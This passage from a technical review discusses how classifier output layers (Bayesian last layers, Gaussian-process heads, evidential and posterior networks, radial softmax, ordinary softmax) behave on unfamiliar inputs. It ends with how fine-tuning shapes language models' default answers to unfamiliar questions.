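| Two classes from | Ordinary, test images | Ordinary, noise | Bayesian, test images | Bayesian, noise |
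|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.989 | 0.764 | 0.506 |
| SVHN | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.807 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.535 |

Confidence on noise came close to 0.5 for three of the four datasets. But confidence on test images fell by 19 to 28 percentage points.

The theorem covers only two classes. With all the classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method had a mean confidence of 0.174 for CIFAR-10 and 0.059 for CIFAR-100. For MNIST, its mean confidence was 0.999 and its AUROC was 0.096, so the network was usually more confident on noise than on digits. This result does not fit Kristiadi and colleagues' conclusion that all their Bayesian methods perform well far from the data. A Laplace approximation over all layers reduced mean confidence for MNIST to 0.556, but it took 151 seconds to make predictions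 for the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 for the last-layer method and 1.2 for the ordinary network. On photographs of house numbers, the last-layer method raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964.

Hoffmann and Klein use a Bayesian last layer to reduce overconfidence in their Alzheimer's model, where the date can lie far outside the training range. They trained the model on 942 observations from 2005 to 2008 and report substantially better long-term predictions than with a non-Bayesian version. Their test sets for later years are small, with 92 observations from 2016 to 2022 and 11 from 2023 to 2025.

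### Variance that outgrows the score

Confidence would keep falling if the variance grew faster than δ². A finite number of ReLU features cannot make the variance grow that fast, because each feature grows at most linearly. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) therefore adds infinitely many ReLU features.

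One method places ReLU units at regular intervals along each input axis, all facing away from the origin, with random weights that average zero. More units switch on as the input moves away from the origin, and each one adds uncertainty. In the limit of infinitely many units, their sum is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. With one input x, its variance is s²|x|³/3, where s² is a constant the designer chooses. With several inputs, the variance is the average of this expression over the coordinates.

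The added function has a mean of zero, so the mean scores do not change. Its variance is negligible near the origin, where the training data lie after centring and rescaling. The data therefore barely constrain the new weights, and the designer can add the function's variance to that of an existing Bayesian network without retraining it.

Since the variance now grows as δ³, the shrunken score falls as δ/δ^1.5 = 1/√δ. The table continues the example with m = 4δ, a variance of δ² for the Bayesian network, and an additional 0.01δ³ from the extension.

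| δ | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | With the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.873 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.654 |

For K classes, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that every class probability tends to 1/K in every direction. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights and uses a version of the approximation above that divides each class's mean score by √(1 + πv_i/8) before applying softmax. Since the divided scores all tend to zero, adding the log prior ln π_i to each after the division would make the output revert to the class priors instead. Adding it before the division would not work, because the growing variance would shrink it to zero.

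Confidence can approach the limit very slowly. In the example, it comes within 0.01 of 0.5 only at δ of about 2.5 million. A larger s² shortens the distance but adds more uncertainty near the data. To make the extension useful at moderate distances, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply it to the network's hidden layers and tune s² on validation data. In their tests, confidence then settled at a small scaling factor.

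The extension's benefit on ordinary OOD images varied with the training dataset. For MNIST, the average FPR@95 over five OOD datasets fell from 0.248 with the Bayesian last layer alone to 0.039 with the extension. For CIFAR-10, the average went from 0.298 to 0.296, and reached 0.242 only when the tuning also used noise images, which slightly worsened calibration on familiar images.

### A Gaussian process as the output layer

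The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process and constrains the feature layers to roughly preserve distances. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) gives the scores for two feature vectors h and h′ a prior covariance proportional to exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). The prior correlation between two inputs' scores therefore falls from 1 towards 0 as the inputs move apart.

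Far from all training features, the covariances with the training examples vanish, so the score returns to its prior distribution, which has mean 0 and, if the constant factor is 1, variance 1. This distribution is the same for every class, so by symmetry the averaged softmax probabilities are 1/K.

Confidence falls far from the training data here mainly because the mean score goes to zero, as in the radial basis function networks of Hein and colleagues. A variance of 1 only divides the score by √(1 + π/8), or 1.18, so a score of 10 would still be 8.5. In the infinite-feature extension, the mean keeps growing, but the variance grows enough to outweigh it.

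Giving the score of class i a prior mean of ln π_i would bring predictions far from the training data close to the class priors, but averaging over the remaining variance would still flatten the probabilities slightly. With two classes and priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the predictions would be about 0.84 and 0.16.

Exact computation is impractical for large datasets, since its cost grows with the cube of the number of training examples. SNGP therefore approximates the Gaussian process with D random features of the form

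φ_d(h) = √(2/D) cos(b_d − w_dᵀh)

The w_d and b_d are random and stay fixed. The inner product of two feature vectors approximates the covariance above. Each class score is a weighted sum of the features with learned weights β, and a Laplace approximation gives the variance. With two classes, the inverse of the weights' covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity plus the sum of p(1 − p)φφᵀ over the training examples, where p is the predicted probability. An example's φφᵀ therefore has weight 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p = 0.999.

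*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) gives the full formula for the resulting distribution, whose mean and variance depend on the input only through the cosines. Because cosines are bounded, the mean and variance are also bounded for fixed weights, and confidence cannot approach 1. But the cosines keep oscillating as a feature vector moves outwards along a straight line, so the mean score and the class probabilities generally do not converge.

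The fluctuations are typically about ‖β‖/√D in size. Suppose D = 1,024 and a training example has a score of 10. Since φ has length about 1, β must have length at least about 10. At that length, far-away scores would typically be about 0.3 in size. If β were ten times as long, they would be about 3, enough to produce confident predictions. With many random features and short weight vectors, the output stays roughly uniform far away, but the approximation doesn't guarantee this as the exact Gaussian process does.

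Kristiadi and colleagues tested another Gaussian-process head, deep kernel learning, which trains a network together with a Gaussian process on its features. On the noise images multiplied by 2,000, its mean confidence was also well above the 0.1 that uniform probabilities would give, at 0.586 for MNIST and 0.565 for CIFAR-10.

According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, SNGP matches an ensemble of networks in calibration and OOD detection with close to the computation of one ordinary network, but it doesn't capture the uncertainty between different solutions that training could have reached. Last-layer Laplace methods have the same limitation because they start from one trained network.

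Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, drew 200,000 random settings of the inner layer in small regression networks, computed the exact Bayesian prediction for each, and weighted the settings by how well they explained the training data. In many cases, several settings had substantial weight but gave distinct predictions. A Gaussian centred on one of these settings would then understate the uncertainty.

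More data may fail to make a fully Bayesian model confident, even on familiar inputs. When Fisher and Marzouk constructed inner layers that explained the data equally well, the spread of the predictions did not shrink as the network and the training set grew together.

### Evidence for each class

An evidential head outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible set of class probabilities. For positive parameters α_1 to α_K, the density at p is proportional to

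p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1)

If A is the sum of the parameters α_i, the probability of class i has mean α_i/A and variance (α_i/A)(1 − α_i/A)/(A + 1). The ratios between the parameters determine the average prediction, and a larger A concentrates the distribution more tightly around it. With two classes, parameters of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give a mean of 0.5, but the first distribution is flat and the second is narrow. The first could represent ignorance, and the second a coin that many tosses have shown to be fair.

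Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace softmax with a function that turns each class score into a non-negative amount of evidence e_i. They set α_i = e_i + 1, so the mean prediction is

p_i = (e_i + 1) / (Σ_j e_j + K)

The head also reports an uncertainty of u = K / (Σ_j e_j + K). In the paper's example with ten classes, evidence of 40 for one class and none for the others gives that class a probability of 41/50 = 0.82, with u = 0.2. With no evidence, every class gets 1/K and u is 1.

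This is again a mixture, with weight 1 − u on the classes' shares of the evidence and weight u on uniform probabilities. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) gives a more general formula, p_i = (e_i + Ka_i) / (Σ_j e_j + K), where base rates a_i that sum to 1 replace the uniform probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) explains that subjective logic, the theory behind the head, permits any base rates. Setting a_i = π_i would make the head return the class priors when there is no evidence.

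An evidential head may still produce large amounts of evidence far from the training data, though. Sensoy and colleagues compute evidence with an activation such as ReLU, and *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) uses softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth version of ReLU. Both grow linearly with a positive score. In the final region of a ReLU network, the evidence for any class whose score has a positive slope therefore grows without limit, and u tends to zero.

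Each class's probability tends to its share of the growing evidence. If only one class's score rises, its probability tends to 1. If two scores rise with slopes of 3 and 1, their probabilities tend to 0.75 and 0.25. The evidence stays bounded only where no score rises, and the output reverts to the base rates only where every score falls. With ten classes, ReLU evidence and one score that rises by 0.5 per unit of distance, the top class has a probability of 0.55 at a distance of 20 and 0.98 at 1,000. Probabilities based on linear evidence thus saturate much more slowly than softmax probabilities, but they can still get close to 1.

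An evidential head can become appropriately uncertain at moderate distances from the training data. When Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated an image of the digit 1, a softmax network classified it as a 2 and later as a 5, with high probability, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply beyond about 50 degrees. Rotation keeps the pixels within their usual range, so this test does not reach the more distant region where evidence must grow.

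### Evidence from a density

*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) computes evidence from a probability density instead of an unbounded score. A network maps the input to a short feature vector h. For each class i, a normalizing flow estimates g_i(h), the density of that class's training features at h. The evidence for class i is e_i = N_i g_i(h), where N_i is the number of training examples in the class.

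Each density integrates to 1, so the evidence for class i integrates to N_i over the whole feature space. Raising it near the training examples leaves less for other places. Charpentier and colleagues add a base count of 1 per class, which makes the default uniform. With base counts proportional to the class priors, the mean prediction takes the form

p_i = π_i (g_i(h) + δ) / Σ_j π_j (g_j(h) + δ)

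where δ is now the total base count divided by the number of training examples. This is the formula that Dey and colleagues use with kernel densities, and it reverts to the class priors wherever all the densities vanish.

The follow-up by Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), *Natural Posterior Network*, needs only one density for all classes. An ordinary linear layer with softmax computes class probabilities q_i, and the density g(h), multiplied by a fixed budget, gives the total evidence n. The prediction is

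p_i = (n q_i + n₀ a_i) / (n + n₀)

where n₀ is the total base count and a_i are the default probabilities. The experiments use n₀ = K and a_i = 1/K, but a_i = π_i would work in the same way.

The paper proves that n tends to zero as almost any input moves infinitely far from the data along a ray. The theorem has three conditions:

- The layers that produce h form a ReLU network, so in each region h = Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a.
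- The rows of V are linearly independent in every region.
- The density has bounded derivatives.

Independent rows ensure that Vx is non-zero for almost every x, so h moves infinitely far out. Independence is a stronger requirement than the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, which only rules out identical rows. The bound on the derivatives rules out ever-narrower spikes in the density. If the density can only change at a limited rate, every peak above a given height contains at least a fixed amount of probability. The total probability is finite, so there can be only finitely many such peaks, and the density must eventually stay below that height.

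The theorem doesn't specify the distance at which this happens. The default dominates only when n is well below n₀, so a larger budget requires a lower density. The theorem also doesn't cover unfamiliar images whose features lie close to those of the training data. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained to classify shapes would probably miss a change of colour.

Their CIFAR-10 results reflect this difference. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (higher is better) for detecting OOD inputs from the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. The last column uses images with pixel values not rescaled to between 0 and 1. Dropout averages predictions made with random units switched off.

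| Method | Accuracy | SVHN house numbers | Unscaled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 88.2% | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| Ensemble | 90.0% | 0.853 | 0.253 |
| Posterior network | 88.0% | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| Natural posterior network | 87.9% | 0.823 | 0.937 |

The density-based heads were far better on the unscaled images, where the theorem is most relevant. On house numbers, they were only slightly better than dropout and worse than the ensemble.

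An ablation in the earlier paper supports using a density. On sensor readings from electric motors, with two classes left out of training, removing the flows reduced the detection score from 0.887 to 0.312. But it also reduced accuracy on the remaining classes from 98.0% to 55.4%, so the change damaged classification as well as the evidence.

A separate evidence output also shows whether a prediction that matches the default was learned from data or results from a lack of it. *PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the natural posterior network to predict how cells respond when an experimenter alters a gene. With little evidence, the prediction defaults to the state of unaltered cells, which would also be the correct prediction for a familiar gene with no effect. Class priors have the same ambiguity. If the priors are 0.9 for no tumour and 0.1 for tumour, an output with those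 values could come from an unfamiliar scan or from a familiar type of scan that shows a tumour 10% of the time.

### Radial softmax as an evidential head

Radial softmax has the same form as these heads. Let the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution be

α_i = exp(c_i − |z_i|) + exp(b_i)

The mean probability α_i/A is then exactly Vagel's output function. The peak term is the evidence for class i, and the floor is its base count. Unlike evidence from ReLU or softplus, the peak term cannot exceed exp(c_i), and it vanishes as the score moves away from zero in either direction. With ten equally common classes and caps of 0.99, the evidence for any class is at most 89.

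When b_i = ln π_i, the base counts sum to 1, compared with K in the head of Sensoy and colleagues. The smaller total doesn't change the mean if the evidence shrinks in the same proportion, but it does change the shape of the distribution. When a parameter is below 1, the density rises without limit as that class's probability approaches zero. With ten parameters of 0.1, the distribution therefore puts most of its weight on near-certain predictions for one class or another, although its mean is still 0.1 for each class. Charpentier and colleagues call parameters below 1 degenerate and count them among the flaws of earlier evidential heads. A designer who wants to use the whole distribution, not only its mean, would have to raise every floor to at least 1 and raise the peaks to match.

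The usual training loss for radial softmax, −log(α_y/A), is one of the three losses that Sensoy and colleagues considered. It depends only on the mean, so training can determine the ratio of the evidence to the floors but not their absolute scale, such as whether the evidence for a class should be 89 or 8,900.

### What evidential losses leave undetermined

The same problem affects evidential heads more generally. Suppose 70% of inputs of a certain kind belong to class 1 and 30% belong to class 2. Under −log(α_y/A), parameters of (7, 3) and (700, 300) have the same loss, although the second pair represents a hundred times as much evidence.

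Sensoy and colleagues preferred a squared-error loss because the alternatives produced excessive evidence in their experiments. For this example, the part of the loss that depends on the total, A, is 0.42/(A + 1), which falls from 0.038 at A = 10 to 0.0004 at A = 1,000. Minimising the loss therefore still pushes the evidence up without limit, however few training examples there are.

Evidential heads are trained with a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. An input that always has the same label can avoid this penalty. But when an input's labels are split 70:30 between two classes, every example incurs it, because evidence for the class that isn't the label counts as wrong. The head therefore tends to output little evidence for ambiguous inputs even if the training set contains a million of them, which conflates aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty.

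*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the losses proposed for evidential heads give the learner no incentive to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Ordinary losses such as cross-entropy work because the observed labels reveal the true class frequencies on average, but the labels don't reveal how uncertain the learner should be about those frequencies.

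In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared the distributions from evidential models with the variation among ordinary models trained on fresh samples from the same source, which they took as the correct amount of uncertainty. In synthetic experiments, the two generally did not match. The researchers concluded that evidential uncertainty can at best be read in relative terms, as higher for one input than for another.

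*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) showed that many evidential losses steer the Dirichlet distribution towards a fixed target that does not depend on the size of the training set. The loss of the posterior network is an example. It averages the cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution and subtracts the distribution's entropy times a weight ρ. If the true class frequencies for an input are η_i, the best parameters are

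α_i = 1 + η_i/ρ

Charpentier and colleagues set ρ to 10⁻⁵, so the target total evidence is 100,000 for every training input, regardless of the dataset's size. In experiments, Shen and colleagues found that evidential models' estimates of epistemic uncertainty likewise hardly shrank as the training set grew. They regard these models as OOD detectors that can work well despite estimating uncertainty poorly.

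This criticism weakens the interpretation of evidence more than it weakens prior reversion. The output reverts as long as the evidence far from the data is small compared with the base counts. In posterior networks, it is small there because densities must integrate to 1, not because of the loss, and the same constraint prevents the evidence from reaching 100,000 everywhere. In radial softmax, it is small because the peak terms decay, if the scores move away from zero. But the distance at which either head reverts depends on the scale of the evidence, which the designer's settings determine more than the data do.

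*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) tries to repair the losses by removing the penalty and the variance term, which favours unlimited evidence. It keeps the mean of the Dirichlet distribution as the essential part and makes the total base count adjustable. These changes remove the pressure towards excessive evidence, but a loss that depends only on the mean still cannot determine the distribution's total count.

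Shen and colleagues propose training several models on resampled data, then training a single evidential head to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This gives the head an explicit target for epistemic uncertainty but requires training the other models first. The target is only as reliable as the models' disagreement, which may not be large far from the data.

For each altered gene in the training set, Cheng and colleagues also measure a statistical distance between groups of cells, which reflects how far apart the groups are and how much the cells within each group vary. An extra loss trains the model's combined confidence score, which includes the evidence and the entropy of the prediction, to rank the genes in the same order as these distances. They report that discarding the least trustworthy predictions improved accuracy by more than 3%. The extra loss constrains only the order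 of the scores, and only for genes in the training set, so for unfamiliar genes the fallback to unaltered cells still relies on the density.

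## The case for keeping softmax

The heads described so far all modify, supplement or replace softmax. The argument for keeping softmax unchanged is that it makes training easy, and that trained networks often lose confidence on unfamiliar inputs without a special output layer.

### Softmax as a training signal

Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University, wrote *Softmax forever, or why I like softmax* (2025) after seeing the harmonic loss paper. The essay's first argument is that softmax follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i, is highest when all classes are equally probable. Out of all valid sets of probabilities, softmax maximises

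Σ_i z_i p_i + H(p)

Softmax gives the probabilities p_i that maximise the expected score, Σ_i p_i z_i, plus the entropy, −Σ_i p_i log p_i. The first term is larger when high-scoring classes get more of the probability, and the second is larger when the probability is spread out. Cho's lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) derives this result with a Lagrange multiplier γ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for p_i to zero gives z_i − log p_i − 1 + γ = 0, so p_i = exp(z_i) exp(γ − 1). The second factor is the same for every class, so it must equal 1/Σ_j exp(z_j) for the probabilities to sum to 1, which gives softmax. With scores of 2 and 0, softmax's probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 give a total of 2.13, compared with 2 for certainty in the first class and 1.69 for an even split.

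This derivation takes the scores as given, so it does not correct scores that are too far apart. It also treats uniform probabilities as the default. Replacing H(p) with −Σ p_i log(p_i/π_i), which is highest at the class priors, changes the solution to softmax with ln π_i added to each score. This version returns the priors when all the scores are zero.

Cho's favourite argument for softmax is that its gradients all shrink to zero only as the prediction approaches the correct label. The gradient of the true class y's log probability with respect to the score of class k is 1 − p_y if k is the true class and −p_k otherwise, so it never exceeds 1 in size. If the true class has a probability of 0.001, its score still gets a gradient of 0.999.

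Cho differentiates the harmonic formula, using the absolute value of a free number a_i as the distance for each class. For a wrong class k, the gradient of the loss with respect to a_k has size n p_k/|a_k|. It grows without limit as a_k approaches zero and falls off as 1/|a_k|ⁿ⁺¹ further out, so one large step early in training could move a score from a region with very large gradients to one with almost none. Cho also expects the true class's score to oscillate around zero. That is a risk for n = 1, where the gradient changes sign abruptly at zero. For n = 2, as in softRmax, the loss with the other scores fixed is log(1 + Ca_y²) for some constant C, which is smooth at zero, so the oscillation objection does not apply.

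Radial softmax avoids the infinite gradients. Its gradient for each class has the same form as softmax's, apart from the sign, multiplied by the share of the class's term that comes from the peak rather than the floor. The gradient therefore stays below 1 but vanishes wherever the floor dominates, even if the prediction is wrong.

Cho admits that softmax's gradient advantage may not matter much, because training only needs to keep making a little progress and optimisers such as Adam cope with awkward gradients. The accuracies of softRmax and harmonic loss support this, since they are mostly close to softmax's. The gradient argument is a reason to expect less trouble in training with softmax, but it has no bearing on what happens far from the data.

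### Why confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel showed in 2016 that softmax confidence alone is a useful OOD detector, for text as well as images. These are some of their results:

| Training data | OOD data | Mean confidence on OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
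| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 0.95 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 0.75 |

The ranking is usually good, but the confidence is often much too high. The digit classifier was 92% confident on average about printed characters, most of which were presumably not digits.

Pearce and colleagues investigated why the ranking works. They found that softmax confidence typically scores an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99 in the literature, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute softmax's success to two effects of ordinary training.

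The arrangement of the final layer's weight vectors helps softmax detect OOD inputs. Softmax gives low confidence only near the boundaries between classes, so it can flag an OOD input only if the input's features land there. Trained networks tend to have weight vectors of similar length, spread evenly in all directions, so with three classes they are about 120 degrees apart. Pearce and colleagues proved that, for equally common classes and under some simplifying assumptions, this arrangement minimises the regularised cross-entropy loss. It also leaves more room near the boundaries for OOD inputs. To test whether this matters, they froze the final weights of a small network in various arrangements and trained the other layers on three of the MNIST digits. Every version reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only the evenly spread weights and the normally trained ones gave a high AUROC on pictures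 of clothing.

The other effect is filtering. The layers of a deep network learn to respond to patterns that separate the training classes. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns, or contains them in odd combinations, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and to point away from all the weight vectors. Pearce and colleagues tested this on images of digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels. They ran about 100 million random images through a trained network and selected the ones it classified with the highest confidence. The selected images were noisy, but all had traits of the digit the network assigned to them.

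If the weight vectors have length 1 and are evenly spread, confidence is roughly

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−r(1/(K − 1) + c)))

where r is the length of the feature vector and c is the cosine of its angle to the closest weight vector. With ten classes, a feature vector of length 10 that points straight along a weight vector gives a confidence of 0.9999. Halving both the length and the cosine lowers this to 0.70. With a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.5, it is 0.27, and at length zero it is 1/K.

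### Feature overlap and extrapolation

Pearce and colleagues also studied why softmax confidence sometimes fails. They trained an 18-layer residual network on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. They then compared softmax entropy as an OOD detector with a density model fitted to the same final-layer features.

Where the density model did better, they blamed extrapolation, in which an input's features lie outside the training clusters but in a region of high softmax confidence. This category also includes cases where the training examples were themselves ambiguous. The density model still fell short of a perfect score, which they attributed to feature overlap, where the network maps an OOD input to the same features as a training example.

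| Training data | AUROC of softmax entropy | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.887 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN | 0.909 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.884 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

On average, overlap was a larger problem than extrapolation. This was true for the three datasets with colour images, but extrapolation was the larger problem for the two simple greyscale ones.

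This is perhaps the best empirical argument against changing only the output layer. No function of the features can tell apart two inputs that have the same features. If the density model detects OOD inputs about as well as anything could from these features, a new output function could raise the mean AUROC by only about 0.04. But any flaw in the density model counts as overlap in this estimate, and training a network with a different head could change its features. AUROC also ignores the level of confidence, which a cap or a floor is meant to control.

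Better features helped more. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on five smaller datasets, including satellite images and photographs of pets. Softmax confidence alone then had a mean AUROC of 0.990, and the density model scored 1.000. However, the OOD images came from unrelated datasets, and they warn that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of OOD data and that their results do not address calibration.

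### Drift towards the class priors

Kang and colleagues found that as inputs become less familiar, the predictions of ordinary networks tend to approach the best constant prediction, which for softmax with cross-entropy is the class priors. Low confidence alone does not show that a network's predictions have reverted to those priors.

The experiments used eight datasets with different kinds of shift, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet objects, skin lesions photographed in another country, and Amazon reviews by new users. The models included convolutional networks and transformers. Some were trained with cross-entropy, some with squared error, and some to predict a mean and a variance.

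To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the training data from the test data. The OOD score is the average probability it assigns to test inputs coming from the test set. A score of 0.5 means it cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always can. For the cross-entropy models, the distance from the priors is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_i p_i log(p_i/π_i), averaged over the test inputs. With ten equally common classes, it is 0 for uniform probabilities and 2.30 for complete certainty. For all three losses, predictions were generally closer to the priors on datasets with higher OOD scores.

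When the classes are equally common, as in CIFAR-10, the KL divergence is ln K minus the entropy, so such datasets can't show whether predictions approach the priors or only become uniform. The models that predict a variance give better evidence that the constant matters. Their best constant prediction has a high variance, and their predicted variance rose on OOD inputs. If the outputs had only shrunk, the variance would have fallen.

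The proposed mechanism starts from the same observation as Pearce and colleagues' filtering, that each layer's weight matrix mostly passes on a few directions and the features of training inputs lie largely along them. The feature vectors of OOD inputs lie less along these directions, so they come out shorter, and the loss accumulates over the layers. By the last layers, the network's constant offsets outweigh what remains of the input. When Kang and colleagues replaced the features entering a late layer with zeros, the output was close to the best constant prediction. They saw the same trends in a 50-layer ImageNet network and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

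Suppose that 10% of training scans show a tumour and the final offsets equal the log priors. A familiar scan's features add 6 to the log odds of a tumour. The table shows what happens if the features change in length but not direction.

| Feature length, relative to the familiar scan | Probability of a tumour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.9999999 |

With shorter features, ordinary softmax reverts to the class priors by itself. With longer ones, it saturates.

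Kang and colleagues also prove a version of the shrinkage in a narrow setting: ReLU networks with no bias terms, two classes, inputs of length at most 1, an exponential loss, and gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In sufficiently deep and wide networks of this kind, each weight matrix effectively passes on a single direction. If the average OOD input has little of that direction in its features at any layer, the final output is small. They do not prove that OOD inputs have little of it, but hypothesise this because training never optimises the network for such inputs.

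A separate result shows that if the network has an offset in its last layer, the offset is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, of the training examples with the smallest margin. As the features shrink to zero, the output approximates the class priors only if these hardest examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set. If 90% of the scans are healthy but the hardest examples split evenly, the offset is zero and each class gets a probability of 0.5.

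### How both results can be true

Hein and colleagues proved that confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray, and this can hold in a network whose predictions also drift towards the priors. In a ReLU network without offsets, multiplying the input by α multiplies every score by α. Suppose a familiar image gives log odds of 6, and an unfamiliar image of the same size gives 0.2. The probabilities are 0.998 and 0.55, which is consistent with the drift. If the unfamiliar image is made 50 times as bright, its log odds rise to 10 and its probability to 0.99995, as the theorem implies.

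Unfamiliar content slows the growth of the gap between scores as an input is scaled up, but the theorem applies as long as the growth rate is not zero. The experiments used unfamiliar inputs of bounded size and did not scale any one input without limit, so the drift offers little protection for inputs such as dates, which have no upper limit.

Pearce and colleagues argue that plots of two-dimensional toy problems mislead people about softmax, because with only two input features, a network has little to filter and the most obvious way to make an outlier is to magnify a training point.

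Rocha and colleagues also conclude that each result is correct in its own setting. Their reasons include normalisation layers and shrinking features. Shrinking features explain the most, because Kang and colleagues saw the same trends without normalisation.

### What the drift does not guarantee

Kang and colleagues describe a tendency that holds on average. If 95 out of 100 unfamiliar images get uniform probabilities over ten classes and the other five get complete certainty, the average KL divergence is only 0.12, but a user still sees five confident errors. Their text results may also overstate this tendency, because they kept only the misclassified reviews in the OOD set, and misclassified examples tend to have lower confidence anyway.

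Kang and colleagues report two exceptions to the usual drift towards a constant prediction. When they altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, the features grew longer and the predictions moved further from the priors, although the images were less familiar. This is expected if the attack pushes features towards the directions that the weights pass on. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the best constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages as the noise increased.

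Later work on OOD detection supports the tendency but finds exceptions in ordinary images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the highest class score generally exceeds the others by more for familiar images, including in CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images. But *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) reports that many OOD inputs happen to match certain feature directions and produce large scores.

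Even a complete return to the priors can leave confidence high. If the priors are 0.9 and 0.1, a network that fully reverts on an unfamiliar scan has a confidence of 0.9, which is higher than its confidence on a real tumour scan to which it gives 0.8. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (2024) describes this pattern in networks trained on classes of unequal size, where OOD inputs get about as much confidence as common classes and detectors mistake rare classes for OOD inputs. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng and Ge, 2025) also reports that unequal class sizes significantly impair detection. A head built for prior reversion would have the same problem if the detector used confidence alone.

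Designers who keep softmax can still lower its confidence after training. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, pass each score through a curve fitted on validation data before applying softmax:

g(z) = −(c/a) log(1 + exp(−a(z − b)))

The curve has a slope of almost c for low scores and flattens above b. The tests used five networks trained on CIFAR-100. With c set to the slope that ordinary temperature scaling would use, the curve gave better calibration than temperature scaling and detected out-of-distribution images about as well. Both methods detected these images better than the unadjusted networks did.

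The curve also changes the probabilities far from the training data, but not to the class priors. Because g levels off at zero for high scores, classes whose scores all keep rising end up with equal probabilities. But g keeps falling for low scores, so if one class's score rises and the rest fall, that class's probability still tends to 1.

### Unfamiliar questions to language models

Language models use softmax to choose each word or word fragment, and they too have a default for unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how this default depends on fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model how to respond. They proposed that when fine-tuning includes questions the model knows too little to answer, the model learns the best blind guess for them and later gives the same guess for other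 unfamiliar questions.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but were always B or C, half each, for unfamiliar ones. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached a quarter for each letter, and the second model's approached half B and half C. The models therefore defaulted to the distribution of answers among the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, rather than the distribution in the whole fine-tuning set.

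The same holds for hedging. A model fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. A model fine-tuned on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers instead. A third model saw just as many "I don't know" labels, but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity, and its rate of hedging did not depend on familiarity.

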